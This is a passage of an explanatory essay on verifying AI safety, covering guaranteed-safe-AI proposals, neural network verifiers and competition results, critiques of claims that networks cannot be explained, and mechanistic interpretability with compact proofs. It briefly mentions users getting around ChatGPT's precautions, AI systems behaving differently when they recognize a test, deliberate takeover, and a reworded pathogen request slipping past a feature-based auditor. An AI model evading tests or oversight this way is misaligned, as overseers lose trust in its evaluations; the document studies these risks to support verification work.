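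The ChatGPT entry has changed most. A small program can now check a language model's proof, as it did for the 123 libraries, so there is objective evidence for some answers. Sifakis allowed for this in 2023 by exempting parts of language with a rigorous meaning, but those parts have since become much more important. Bloomfield and Rushby note that conventional software can check the solutions to some tasks that need AI. The original entry is harder to dispute for advice, conversation and most research, where people still have to judge the answers, and even many correct proofs are not evidence that the model will give safe advice.

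### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to give AI systems a complete argument from hazards to proof, instead of relying on checks around them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a family of approaches with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
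- A verifier produces a guarantee that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. This can be a proof, or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

These correspond to A, R and the deductive links of the safety case. The world model is necessary because harm happens in the world. Without one, a verifier can only check a relation between inputs and outputs, such as "the program never outputs a dose above 50 milligrams". It can't check whether a dose will harm a patient, which also depends on the patient.

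The verifier doesn't have to understand the AI system if it can check each output. For example, a simple checker could guarantee that a completely opaque chess program never makes an illegal move. This makes the approach attractive for neural networks, because the explanation has to cover the network's surroundings instead of the network itself.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide the required confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its precautions within a day of its release. An attacker may also find inputs that testers missed, and a system might behave differently because it recognizes a test. As an example of what theory can contribute, the paper cites figures that a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, while bridges now fail at a rate below 0.4% per decade. Better steel and inspections presumably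 also contributed to this improvement, and a bridge can't recognize an inspection the way an AI system might recognize a test.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide if it were built successfully. Level 0 has no explicit model, and level 1 uses a trained but opaque simulator to predict what will happen. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a model of causes and probabilities. At level 4, the model is proven to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. The paper ranks specifications in a similar way, and the highest level is a specification that captures everything people might want in every context.

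Engineers already write specifications for confined settings, such as collision avoidance in robots and the software in medical devices, where a few equations describe the relevant surroundings. Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and how, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of an opaque network.

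### Whether anyone can model the open world

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough, even in principle. Chaos limits predictions of the planets' motion even though astronomers know the laws and have excellent measurements, and people modeling an economy have neither. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to this objection.

A world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose someone proves that a system is safe for n steps according to a model, and the model has at most probability ε of being wrong at each step. The system is then safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

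This is correct, but someone has to find ε. If a system takes ten steps per second for a year, n is about 3 × 10⁸, and a 99% guarantee needs an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Comparing the model with the world would establish this ε only after 3/ε steps without a mismatch, which would take about 300 years. Checking the world model therefore runs into the same problem as testing the AI system, unless physics or another established theory gives independent grounds to trust the model. Still, the approach has an advantage over testing the AI system directly. Three hundred robots in similar warehouses could collect this evidence in a year, and engineers could reuse the model to verify the next version of the robots' software, as long as the new version didn't take the robots into situations where the model hadn't been checked.

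A model doesn't have to predict what people will do, either. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest a nondeterministic world model instead, which allows a set of possible behaviors for each person, as the lift model does for its passengers. The larger the set, the less the verifier can prove. If a pedestrian may do anything, including jumping in front of a car at the last moment, the verifier can prove a car safe only if it stays parked. If a chatbot's user may do anything with an answer, almost no useful answer can be proved safe. Engineers therefore have to exclude some behavior, and they need evidence about how people behave to tell whether they've excluded too much.

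The second reply is that an AI system can seriously endanger humanity only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, which requires that sufficiently accurate models of the world be possible. This applies more to deliberate takeovers than to accidents, since a system can cause an accident because its model is poor. The reply also proves less than the approach needs, because a guarantee has to cover everything that might go wrong, while a planner needs only one plan that works and can revise it along the way. The planner's model may also be as opaque as a neural network, in which case nobody could audit it.

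The third reply is that the objection applies to every way of making AI safe, because all of them rely on beliefs about the world. A world model at least makes these beliefs explicit, which is useful. The engineers of the A320 might have questioned the assumption about the two legs if someone had written it down next to the tailwind limit. But some approaches need to assume more than others. A switch that cuts a robot's power when it crosses a painted line relies on assumptions about the sensor, the switch and the robot's stopping distance, while a proof that the robot will never injure anyone relies on many more.

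Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposals speculative and rely on outside checks instead. Critics also point to gaps in particular sciences. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification for automated medical research could limit how harmful the molecules it finds may be. They concede that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. A speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, thinks the biology behind such proposals would take something like a thousand years of progress, and notes that the function of about 40% of human RNA is still unknown. The thousand years are a figure of speech, and AI may speed up the work considerably. But biologists would still have to do experiments on cells and wait for the results, whereas proofs need only computation.

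Progress since 2024 has been uneven for the same reason. AI has made the verifier's work much easier for software, as the 2026 proofs about libraries and Signal show, but it has done less to show that models of the physical and social world are accurate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a survey of research directions, includes formal world models but describes them as still hard to build. It also lists two related programs. One would build systems from smaller verified components, starting with the hardware. The other would extract what a neural network has learned and turn it into verified code.

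The second program could reduce the need to trust the network, but probably not for everything the network has learned. The *Singapore Consensus* gives the example of a physicist who can write a program to steer a rocket but can't write down how she recognizes her mother.

In Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, engineers can combine strong models with weak ones, for instance by modeling a system's sensors rigorously and its interactions with people more loosely. A delivery robot might then have a verified model of its brakes and a rough statistical model of how children move on a pavement. A proof that the robot will stop in time would depend on both, so a more rigorous model of the brakes would not correct a wrong estimate of how fast a child can run into its path.

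## Why a trained neural network has an exact model but not a usable one

The delivery robot would probably use a neural network to detect the child. Its engineers would know every number in that network and could describe how it turns a camera image into an answer more exactly than they could describe the robot's brakes. They still couldn't work out from this whether the network will ever miss a child.

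### What a network computes

A neural network consists of nodes arranged in layers. Each node takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0. Training sets the weights and biases, which usually stay fixed afterwards. In a feed-forward network, numbers only pass forward from layer to layer.

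Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, use a small network with inputs x₁ and x₂ as their running example:

- z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)
- y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

For the inputs 1 and 0, z₁ and z₂ are both 1, z₃ is 4, z₄ is 1, and the outputs are 4 and −9. If the outputs are scores for two labels, the network scores the first label higher. We can also prove that it never scores the second label higher. ReLU never gives a negative number, so y₁ is at least 0 and y₂ is at most 0, whatever the inputs.

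The equation for compositionality holds exactly for a trained neural network, because each layer is a known function and the behavior of two layers in a row is one function applied to the result of the other. Unlike the two coils, a layer follows the same law whatever its neighbors are. The network therefore has a model that is exact apart from rounding errors. That model falls short of Sifakis's definition only because it is not tractable.

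Sifakis writes that extracting a model of a network's behavior is "theoretically possible", because we know its structure and the function that each node computes. But he thinks the nonlinear functions and the complexity of the structure make it infeasible for now. His equations for digital circuits failed in the same way. The formula for a network with a billion weights also has a billion weights, and its only obvious use is to calculate one output from one input, which is the same as running the network.

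### Two nodes

A two-node network is enough to show where the difficulty comes from. Let f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, and suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

The quick method is to bound each node separately. ReLU(x) is at most 1 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so the output is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The real maximum is 1, because f(x) is the absolute value of x. An output of 2 would need x to be 1 for one node and −1 for the other. Bounding the nodes separately ignores that they share an input, just as the first abstraction of the railway left out the controller, and it produces the same kind of spurious counterexample.

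An exact method splits the problem into cases. A node is "on" if it passes its sum along and "off" if it outputs 0. Once we fix which nodes are on, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to analyze. If x is positive, the first node is on, the second is off, and f(x) = x. If x is negative, the first is off, the second is on, and f(x) = −x. The output is at most 1 in both cases.

Every additional node can double the number of cases. Thirty nodes have 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion, and 300 nodes have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Not every combination can occur. For example, our two nodes are both on or both off only at x = 0, if at all. But a program has to find out which combinations are possible, and *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the worst case for n nodes as solving 2ⁿ linear problems.

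Better bounds can avoid some of this work. If a node's sum z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, the straight line that joins its two end values. ReLU(x) is therefore at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives an upper bound of exactly 1 on ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), without splitting any cases.

The lines don't always work so well. Suppose both inputs to Kwiatkowska and Zhang's network range from −1 to 1, and we want an upper bound on z₁ + z₂. Bounding z₁ and z₂ separately gives 4. The lines give (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The true maximum is 2. In a deep network, each layer's loose bounds become the next layer's inputs, so the error can grow with each layer.

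The best current tools combine the two methods by bounding the whole network with lines and splitting cases only where the bounds are too loose. They also don't split any node whose sum has the same sign over the whole range of inputs. If x is only between 0.2 and 1, the first of our two nodes is always on and the second is always off, so there is nothing to split. Questions about a small range of inputs are therefore much easier than questions about all inputs.

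### How hard verification is in the worst case

Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input in a given range produces an output in a given range. If someone supplies such an input, we can check it by running the network once. But every known method for finding one, or showing that none exists, can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

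A ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle, so answering a question about its outputs can be as hard as solving the puzzle. Let a, b and c each be 0 for "false" or 1 for "true". The node ReLU(1 − a − b − c) outputs 1 if the condition "a or b or c" is violated and 0 if it is met, so a network with one such node per condition can count the violations. To exclude values between 0 and 1, the network can also add up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables, since this term is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. Both totals can be 0 at once exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for checking whether they can would give a fast method for every problem in the large class called NP, and most computer scientists think no such method exists.

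Assuming P and NP differ, this result rules out any method that works quickly on *every* network, but it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to analyze. Verifying ordinary programs is harder still in this sense, since Turing's halting problem rules out any method that always works, fast or slow. Engineers were still able to verify seL4 because its code has a structure that people can follow. Such theorems therefore don't explain why networks are harder to analyze than software in practice.

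### What verifiers can do now

Katz and colleagues built a solver called Reluplex that at first ignores the ReLU conditions and solves only the linear part of the problem. The bounds it finds along the way often show that a node is always on or always off, which removes many cases the solver would otherwise have to check. They used it on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLU nodes each, about ten times the size of the largest networks that earlier methods could verify.

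Verifiers have improved greatly since then. According to Bassan's 2025 slides, *Formal XAI*, they could handle networks of about 10 million neurons. An annual competition tests them on tasks that each consist of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool settles a task by proving the property or finding a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. The runner-up, which its developers made in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108.

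The winner's results varied a lot between types of task:

| Networks | Parameters per network | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice over ranges of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | Certificate valid for every state in a bounded region | 12 of 12 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Label survives small changes to some or all pixels | 18 of 18 |
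| Two classifiers for 100 types of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Label survives small changes to the image | 160 of 200 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label survives tiny changes to the image | 123 of 200 |

A network's parameters are its weights and biases. A task is settled when the tool either proves or refutes the property. For ACAS Xu, the tool proved 139 properties and refuted the other 47.

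Size is a poor guide to difficulty, as with transition systems. VGGNet16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner settled every VGGNet16 task. Some of those tasks change only one pixel, which leaves few nodes undecided. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain nonlinear functions besides ReLU, and the organizers excluded transformer tasks that a simple method could already prove.

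One other tool, ACT, is listed as solving all 200 transformer tasks. This result is hard to interpret because the benchmark's designers had removed every task for which they could find a counterexample, so the remaining tasks can hardly expose a tool that wrongly reports a proof. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere, though several other tools gave dozens. Verifiers are programs and contain bugs, and the organizers eventually want each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

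Some questions take too long to answer even about classifiers trained to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen ran the verification tool α,β-CROWN on 60,000 tasks for six such classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It failed to settle 2,994 of them. One of the networks labeled 85% of its test images correctly, but the tool could guarantee that the label would stay correct under small changes to the image for only 60%.

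These proofs usually treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. A tool can therefore prove that an output never exceeds a limit when the real program slightly exceeds it. The competition's rules allow for such small differences. The organizers rerun the network on every claimed counterexample. If the output comes within 0.0001 of violating the property without doing so, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof.

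These methods are still far from working on whole language models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, check individual layers because verifiers don't yet scale to a whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports guarantees for part of the first two layers of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports verifying one ability at the scale of GPT-2, closing quotation marks correctly, for a modified version of the model on a fixed set of prompts.

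### A language model as a transition system

A language model also has an exact model in the form of a transition system, which engineers use to model software. Its state is the text so far, and each step adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. The weights determine the probability of each possible step. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum context of 1,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ full contexts, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. The number of states is finite, but nobody could ever list them all.

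The number of states is only part of the problem. A processor's cache has far more, yet engineers prove theorems about processors because a short formula can describe a vast number of states. Nobody has a comparable formula for "all texts after which this model will explain how to make a poison".

Without such a formula, a verifier can only try texts. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only query a model needs, in the worst case, about as many queries as there are possible texts, because any text it skips might be the one that gets a bad answer. No such verifier can avoid this limit, but one that reads the weights can, as those in the competition do.

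Agarwal and colleagues want to replace the model with a simpler machine that has a finite number of states and weighted steps between them. Their method for very simple transformers first tabulates the model's outputs for every pair of short texts. Limiting the length of the texts keeps the table finite, but with 50,000 tokens and texts of at most two tokens, it would still have about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries.

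Language models typically pick each token at random, using probabilities that, mathematically, are never exactly 0. Every text is therefore possible, so no safety property that forbids a text can be strictly true. Operators can exclude unlikely tokens, or they can bound the probability of a bad text, though such a bound is harder to calculate than a single run of the model.

### Nothing precise to verify

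A faster verifier would still need a property to prove. For ACAS Xu, engineers can write one down because the inputs are quantities such as distances, angles and speeds. But a pedestrian detector takes pixel values, and "pedestrian" is as hard to define over pixels as "cat" was. "Harmful" is similarly hard to define over sequences of tokens. Kwiatkowska and Zhang point out that even traffic signs are hard to specify, because the specification must cover every sign a driver may meet, including damaged and unusual ones.

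Researchers mostly verify a substitute called local robustness. They take a photograph labeled by a person, allow every pixel value to change by up to ε, and check whether the network gives the right label for all the resulting images. Suppose the photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, as in the transformer tasks, and each number may stay the same or go up or down by one brightness step. A proof can then cover up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, images, far more than anyone could test, but they all look like the same photograph. The proof doesn't cover a second photograph of the same scene taken a moment later.

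The substitute is even weaker for language. One set of competition tasks uses small classifiers that should recognize, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The designers rephrased each question in several ways and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box around those points, and the verifier has to show that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

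The winner proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662, but neither result translates directly into one about meaning. This is because a rephrased question may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

A cleverer way around the problem for cameras is to train a second network to generate images from a few meaningful quantities, connect it to the first, and verify the pair. The competition includes a generator that draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, connected to a network that estimates the distance from the picture. The property "the estimate is close to the true distance" is then precise. But whether the result applies to real images depends on how closely the generated pictures resemble them. Sifakis raised the same objection to simulated miles.

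A pedestrian detector written by hand in ordinary code would lack a specification too, so the missing definition isn't a fault of neural networks. A network that multiplies numbers has a perfect specification but may be as hard to analyze as any other. An engineer who wants a proof needs both a specification and a way to analyze the network, and progress on verifiers helps only with the analysis.

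### Arguments that networks cannot be explained

Many critics go further than Sifakis and argue that the obstacle is permanent. One argument is that an engineer can understand transistors, the wiring of a processor, the programming language and the training procedure, and still not know what a trained network is doing. Understanding every part and every connection is therefore not enough to understand the whole.

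This is correct, and it is also true of ordinary software. Someone could watch every logic gate in a computer, confirm that each works properly, and never notice that the program is stealing passwords. People still understand large programs because programmers divide them into functions and modules that each have a describable job. The argument shows that understanding the smallest parts isn't enough, but it doesn't settle whether a network has useful larger parts.

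Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University, argues in an article for BCS, the British professional body for computing, that current AI systems have no internal structure that relates meaningfully to what they do. He says engineers therefore can't build, verify or reuse them piece by piece, and have no descriptions at intermediate levels, comparable to the instruction set between a computer's gates and its programs. They can only test the whole system, without any useful measure of coverage, and retraining to fix one error may introduce others anywhere. He attributes this to "foundational reasons" and thinks nobody should use such systems for serious applications.

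Boiten calls this behavior emergent and treats emergence as nearly the opposite of compositionality, but a network is compositional in the strict sense, since its layers determine its behavior exactly. His objection is better put as the lack of a known way to divide the network into parts whose behavior people can describe briefly. That is good evidence about the present and a good reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that no such division exists or that nobody could train a network to have one. Boiten himself would "love to see compositional approaches to neural networks", and he says he would be happy to be proved wrong about current systems being a dead end.

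In a post for Communications of the ACM, the AI researcher Walid Saba claims to prove that nobody can ever explain a neural network. He argues that explanation requires meaning, that meaning requires a composition that can be reversed, and that neural networks have no reversible composition. His example is a node with two inputs and an output of 0.87. Infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights give 0.87, so nobody can tell from the output which combination produced it.

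The example leaves out that we know the weights and can record the inputs. If the weights are 0.5 and 0.3 and the inputs were 0.9 and 1.4, we can calculate that the contributions were 0.45 and 0.42. Irreversible steps are also common in systems that people understand completely, so Saba's second premise would imply that those systems can't be explained. A calculator that shows 12 may have added 5 and 7 or 4 and 8, and an AND gate that outputs 0 could have had any of three pairs of inputs.

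This reply doesn't fully answer Saba's worry, because we can know that 0.9 came from another node without knowing what it stands for. Saba denies that any node or group of nodes has a meaning that people could capture, but earlier in the same post he writes that a group of nodes usually represents some noticeable feature, such as a cat's whiskers. His premises don't rule out that researchers could identify such groups.

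Landgrebe (2022), in *Certifiable AI*, argues instead from the size of the network. He defines explaining a system as stating exactly or almost exactly how causes inside it lead to its outputs, as Maxwell's equations do for electromagnetic fields with a handful of variables. A large network has millions or billions of interacting terms, and people can only understand models with very few variables. Landgrebe concludes that explanation is certain to fail, and that people can get at most an interpretation, which gives them a subjective sense of what the network does.

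Landgrebe is right that nobody can keep a billion terms in mind, but nobody can do this for the transistors in a processor either. People can understand a processor because they can describe it at several levels, each with few enough parts to think about, and because programs can do the reasoning that is too long for a person. A proof checker, for example, can check millions of lines. Landgrebe's conclusion would follow if no shorter description of a network existed at any level, but he doesn't show this. He also reports that researchers found an image classifier that recognized horses by text printed on the pictures. When they put the text on pictures of cars, it classified the cars as horses. This explains only a small part of the network's behavior, but the explanation is causal.

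### Lookup tables and networks

Worden (2026) gives the most careful version of the argument in *AI and World Models*. He imagines a device that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, we know only that those 120 entries are right, because we have no theory that connects them to the rest. We do have such a theory for a normal calculator, so tests that give us confidence in the theory also give us confidence in the untested cases. Worden argues that a neural network is like the table, because a theory of it would be a list of billions of unrelated weights. He concludes that a tractable theory is "literally not possible" and that nobody can deduce any general property that holds across a set of inputs.

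The last claim is false, since the winning tool in the 2026 competition proved 1,982 such properties. Some of them go well beyond small changes to one picture. The tasks with safety certificates involve checking that a system starting anywhere in a safe region never leaves it. This property is a form of inductive invariant, and the tool proved it for six of the 12 networks and refuted it for the other six.

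Worden's reason for the claim is that an arbitrarily small change in the input might completely change the output. For a network of ReLU nodes, this isn't true of the output scores. Each layer can magnify a change by at most a fixed factor, which we can calculate from its weights. In the two-node example, moving x by 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.01. A small change can still flip the label if two scores are nearly equal, and for deep networks the calculated bound is often useless. If each of 30 layers could double a change, the bound would allow the output to change by about a billion times as much as the input. Agarwal and colleagues criticize such bounds for growing with each layer. Worden's practical concern is therefore reasonable, but it is about how good our bounds are.

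The comparison with a table is also misleading because a table contains nothing about cases its maker left out, while trained networks often give good answers to inputs that nobody has tried before. A language model with a few billion weights can continue any of 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts, so it can't be storing a separate answer for each. It must be using regularities that cover many texts. The weights are therefore not a list of unrelated facts, though people may not be able to find these regularities or put them into words.

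Some objects have no short description. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible tables of 1,000 binary entries but fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 900 bits, so at most one table in 2¹⁰⁰ has a description that short. If a trained network resembled a typical table, Worden would be right about it. But he would need evidence of that resemblance, and networks' ability to handle new inputs is evidence against it. A network could also combine regularities that researchers can describe with many special cases that they can't. Worden himself writes, in summing up, that things which appear impossible today may be feasible tomorrow.

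## Attempts to find or build compositional structure in neural networks

The layers of a trained network are technically parts, but they are too large and tangled for anyone to reason about. Some researchers therefore search trained networks for groups of nodes and weights whose function people can describe. Others constrain a network from the start so that it has such parts.

### Propose, intervene, check

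Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a trained network carries out. Its practitioners look for features and circuits. A feature is a pattern of activations (the numbers that nodes output) that goes with something people can name, such as being inside a quotation. A circuit is a group of connected nodes that computes some features from others. The work usually has three steps:

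1. Run the network on many inputs, see which activations go with which properties of the input, and propose a circuit.
2. Intervene on the circuit while the network runs. For example, replace a node's activation with its average over many inputs, or with the activation it had on a different input.
3. Compare the changed network's output with the output that the proposed circuit predicts.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. A researcher thinks it first calculates s = a + b, stores s in a certain group of nodes, and then adds c. She runs it on 4, 5, 6, where s would be 9, and saves the group's activations. Then she runs it on 1, 2, 3, but replaces the group's activations with the saved ones. If she is right, the output is 9 + 3 = 12. If the group stores only a, the output is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. Without the replacement, the outputs are 15 and 6 under both theories.

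Causal abstraction states exactly what such experiments test. Let N be the network and H a simpler model with a few named variables, such as s. The researcher picks a separate group of N's activations for each variable of H, and a function τ that translates each group's activations into a value of its variable. H is a causal abstraction of N if, for every input x and every intervention i that sets some of these groups,

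τ(N(x, i)) = H(τ(x), τ(i))

Atticus Geiger and colleagues have proposed causal abstraction as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. It requires a simpler model to agree with the network even after an intervention, which changes a value inside the network. Running the network with the intervention and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the input and the intervention and then running the simpler model. This is stricter than the abstractions used in model checking, which only have to allow every run of the detailed system.

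The definition covers every input and every intervention, but in practice a researcher can usually test only a sample of them. A match also reveals less about the network if τ does much of the computation. In the example, the output would also be 12 if the group stored a and b separately and never added them, because τ could add them.

### Features read from a stand-in

In a language model, a single node is typically active for many unrelated inputs, so nodes make poor features. Researchers therefore often train a second, more readable network to imitate part of the model. A sparse autoencoder reproduces a layer's activations from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which are 0 for any given input. A transcoder uses a similar list to reproduce a layer's output from its input. The nonzero numbers show which features are active, and another language model labels each feature by summarizing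 the inputs that activate it.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced circuits through a stand-in for their model Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers doing this kind of work can correct the stand-in's errors separately for each prompt. Ladner and Althoff object that such corrections partly defeat the purpose, which is to find the mechanism the model itself uses.

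They also tested whether the features survive rewording. In their example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features about pathogens. After a slight rewording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through. They compared the 20 strongest features before and after rewording in five families of small language models. In the layer that changed most, replacing one word with a synonym left an overlap equivalent to roughly 9 to 16 of the 20 features, depending on the model and the stand-in. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 2 and 11.

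Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. GPT-2's next-word prediction changed for 21% of the single-synonym substitutions, and a faithful explanation should change when the model's behavior does. To separate the model's instability from the explanation's, Ladner and Althoff used a neural network verifier to bound how far a stand-in can differ from the model for every input in a small region around a sentence. For GPT-2, the gap was substantial in every layer and grew in later ones. Searches for inputs that produce large gaps also found larger ones in later layers, so loose bounds do not explain the growth.

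Retraining one of the autoencoders for GPT-2 with the verifier's bound in the training objective cut the proven gap by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee a place among the strongest features for only two or three of the top 20. They also cite findings that autoencoders get similar label scores whether the underlying model is trained or has random weights, and that two autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features.

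One plan for verifying a whole model is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning. For each block of layers, a verifier would show that the block maps every input in one region to an output in another. If each output region fits inside the next block's input region, the local proofs combine into one about the whole model. So far the output regions don't fit. At layer 6 of GPT-2, for instance, the input regions are about five times too small.

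### Compact proofs

Understanding a mechanism should make it possible to prove things about it with less computation than trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses this idea to measure how good an explanation is.

They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has about 8,300 weights and a single attention head, which calculates a weighted average of information from the four positions. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the possible inputs.

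By examining the weights, the team found that the attention head gives larger numbers more attention and copies what it reads to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4. For the input 20, 18, 5, 3, the 20 gets about 12 times as much attention as the 18 and about 92% of the total, so the network outputs 20.

Each proof uses a program that takes the weights of any such network and computes a lower bound on its true accuracy. A mathematical argument shows that this bound always holds. Running the program on one network completes the proof for that network, and the number of operations in the run measures the proof's length. Wherever the explanation doesn't determine what the network does, the program assumes the worst case.

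The team wrote 102 versions of the program. These four show the range (the true accuracy is 99.9%):

| Method | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only simple inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the network separately, with a correction | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without the correction | about 2 million | 34.9% |

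The simple inputs contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Because attention produces a weighted average, a network that is right on all the simple inputs related to a given input is also right on that input. Checking only the simple inputs makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points.

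The correction addresses the problem from the two-node network, where bounding each part separately failed to account for their shared input. Suppose f is 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1, while g is 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives a lower bound of only 0. If we first move the part of g that depends only on y to f, the bound becomes 10. In the experiment, this correction doubled the proven accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

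Proofs that used more of the explanation were generally shorter but proved less. The programs whose compute would grow most slowly with vocabulary size proved an accuracy of only 28% to 32%. Gross and colleagues trace the loss to small irregularities in the weights that have no known structure. The pattern that makes attention rise with the size of a number is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, so the explanation leaves out very little. But a worst-case proof has to assume that the irregularities in different matrices combine in the most harmful way. The sum of 1,000 independent errors of +1 or −1 is typically around 32 in size, but in the worst case it is 1,000.

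The proven figures are also averages over all inputs. A bound of 95.3% allows wrong answers on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, so it would establish a safety property only if the property tolerated that many failures.

### What happened on harder networks

The transformers in this experiment had no ReLU nodes. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer of 512 ReLU nodes in a network that adds whole numbers modulo 59, starting again from 0 after 58. Such a network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, so that adding numbers means adding angles. It averages the points for the two numbers, which gives a point at half the sum of their angles. It then has to double that angle, which a linear calculation can't do.

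Earlier researchers had confirmed that the ReLU layer doubles the angle by trying every input. Yip and colleagues worked out how it does so. Let θ be the angle for a + b and γ the angle for a possible answer c. Then

∫ ReLU(cos(θ/2 + φ)) cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(θ − γ)

where φ runs once around the circle. The right side is largest when γ equals θ, which is the correct answer. Each node contributes one thin rectangle to the area under this curve, and the layer adds up the rectangles, as a student does when approximating an integral by hand.

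The true error of this approximation was 3% to 5%, but the upper bound that the team could prove without trying all inputs was 48% to 70%, over ten times the true error. The bound still shows that the explanation captures something, since a useless explanation would give no bound below 100%. The team also trained 151 such networks from different initializations, and in 100 of them every node fitted a central part of the pattern.

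In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to compare explanations. Their networks receive two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and must output the result of applying one after the other. Two other teams had already published different accounts of how such networks work. Wu and colleagues turned one of these accounts into a proof method, but it could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any network. A proof method based on their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for about half the networks, and inspection showed that many of these worked differently from the explanation.

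One of the other teams had used interventions to support its explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that the explanation couldn't fit, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. Interventions can therefore refute an explanation, but passing them is only weak evidence for it. Compact proofs have the opposite weakness, since a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation but a bound of 0% may only mean that the proof was poorly constructed.

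In a 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross says noise is one of the biggest obstacles to proofs about larger networks. He describes projects that try to fine-tune networks until the noise is small enough for a proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded his team's work, took another direction, writing in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that provable guarantees for large networks are "unworkable as a long-term goal".

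### Estimates instead of proofs

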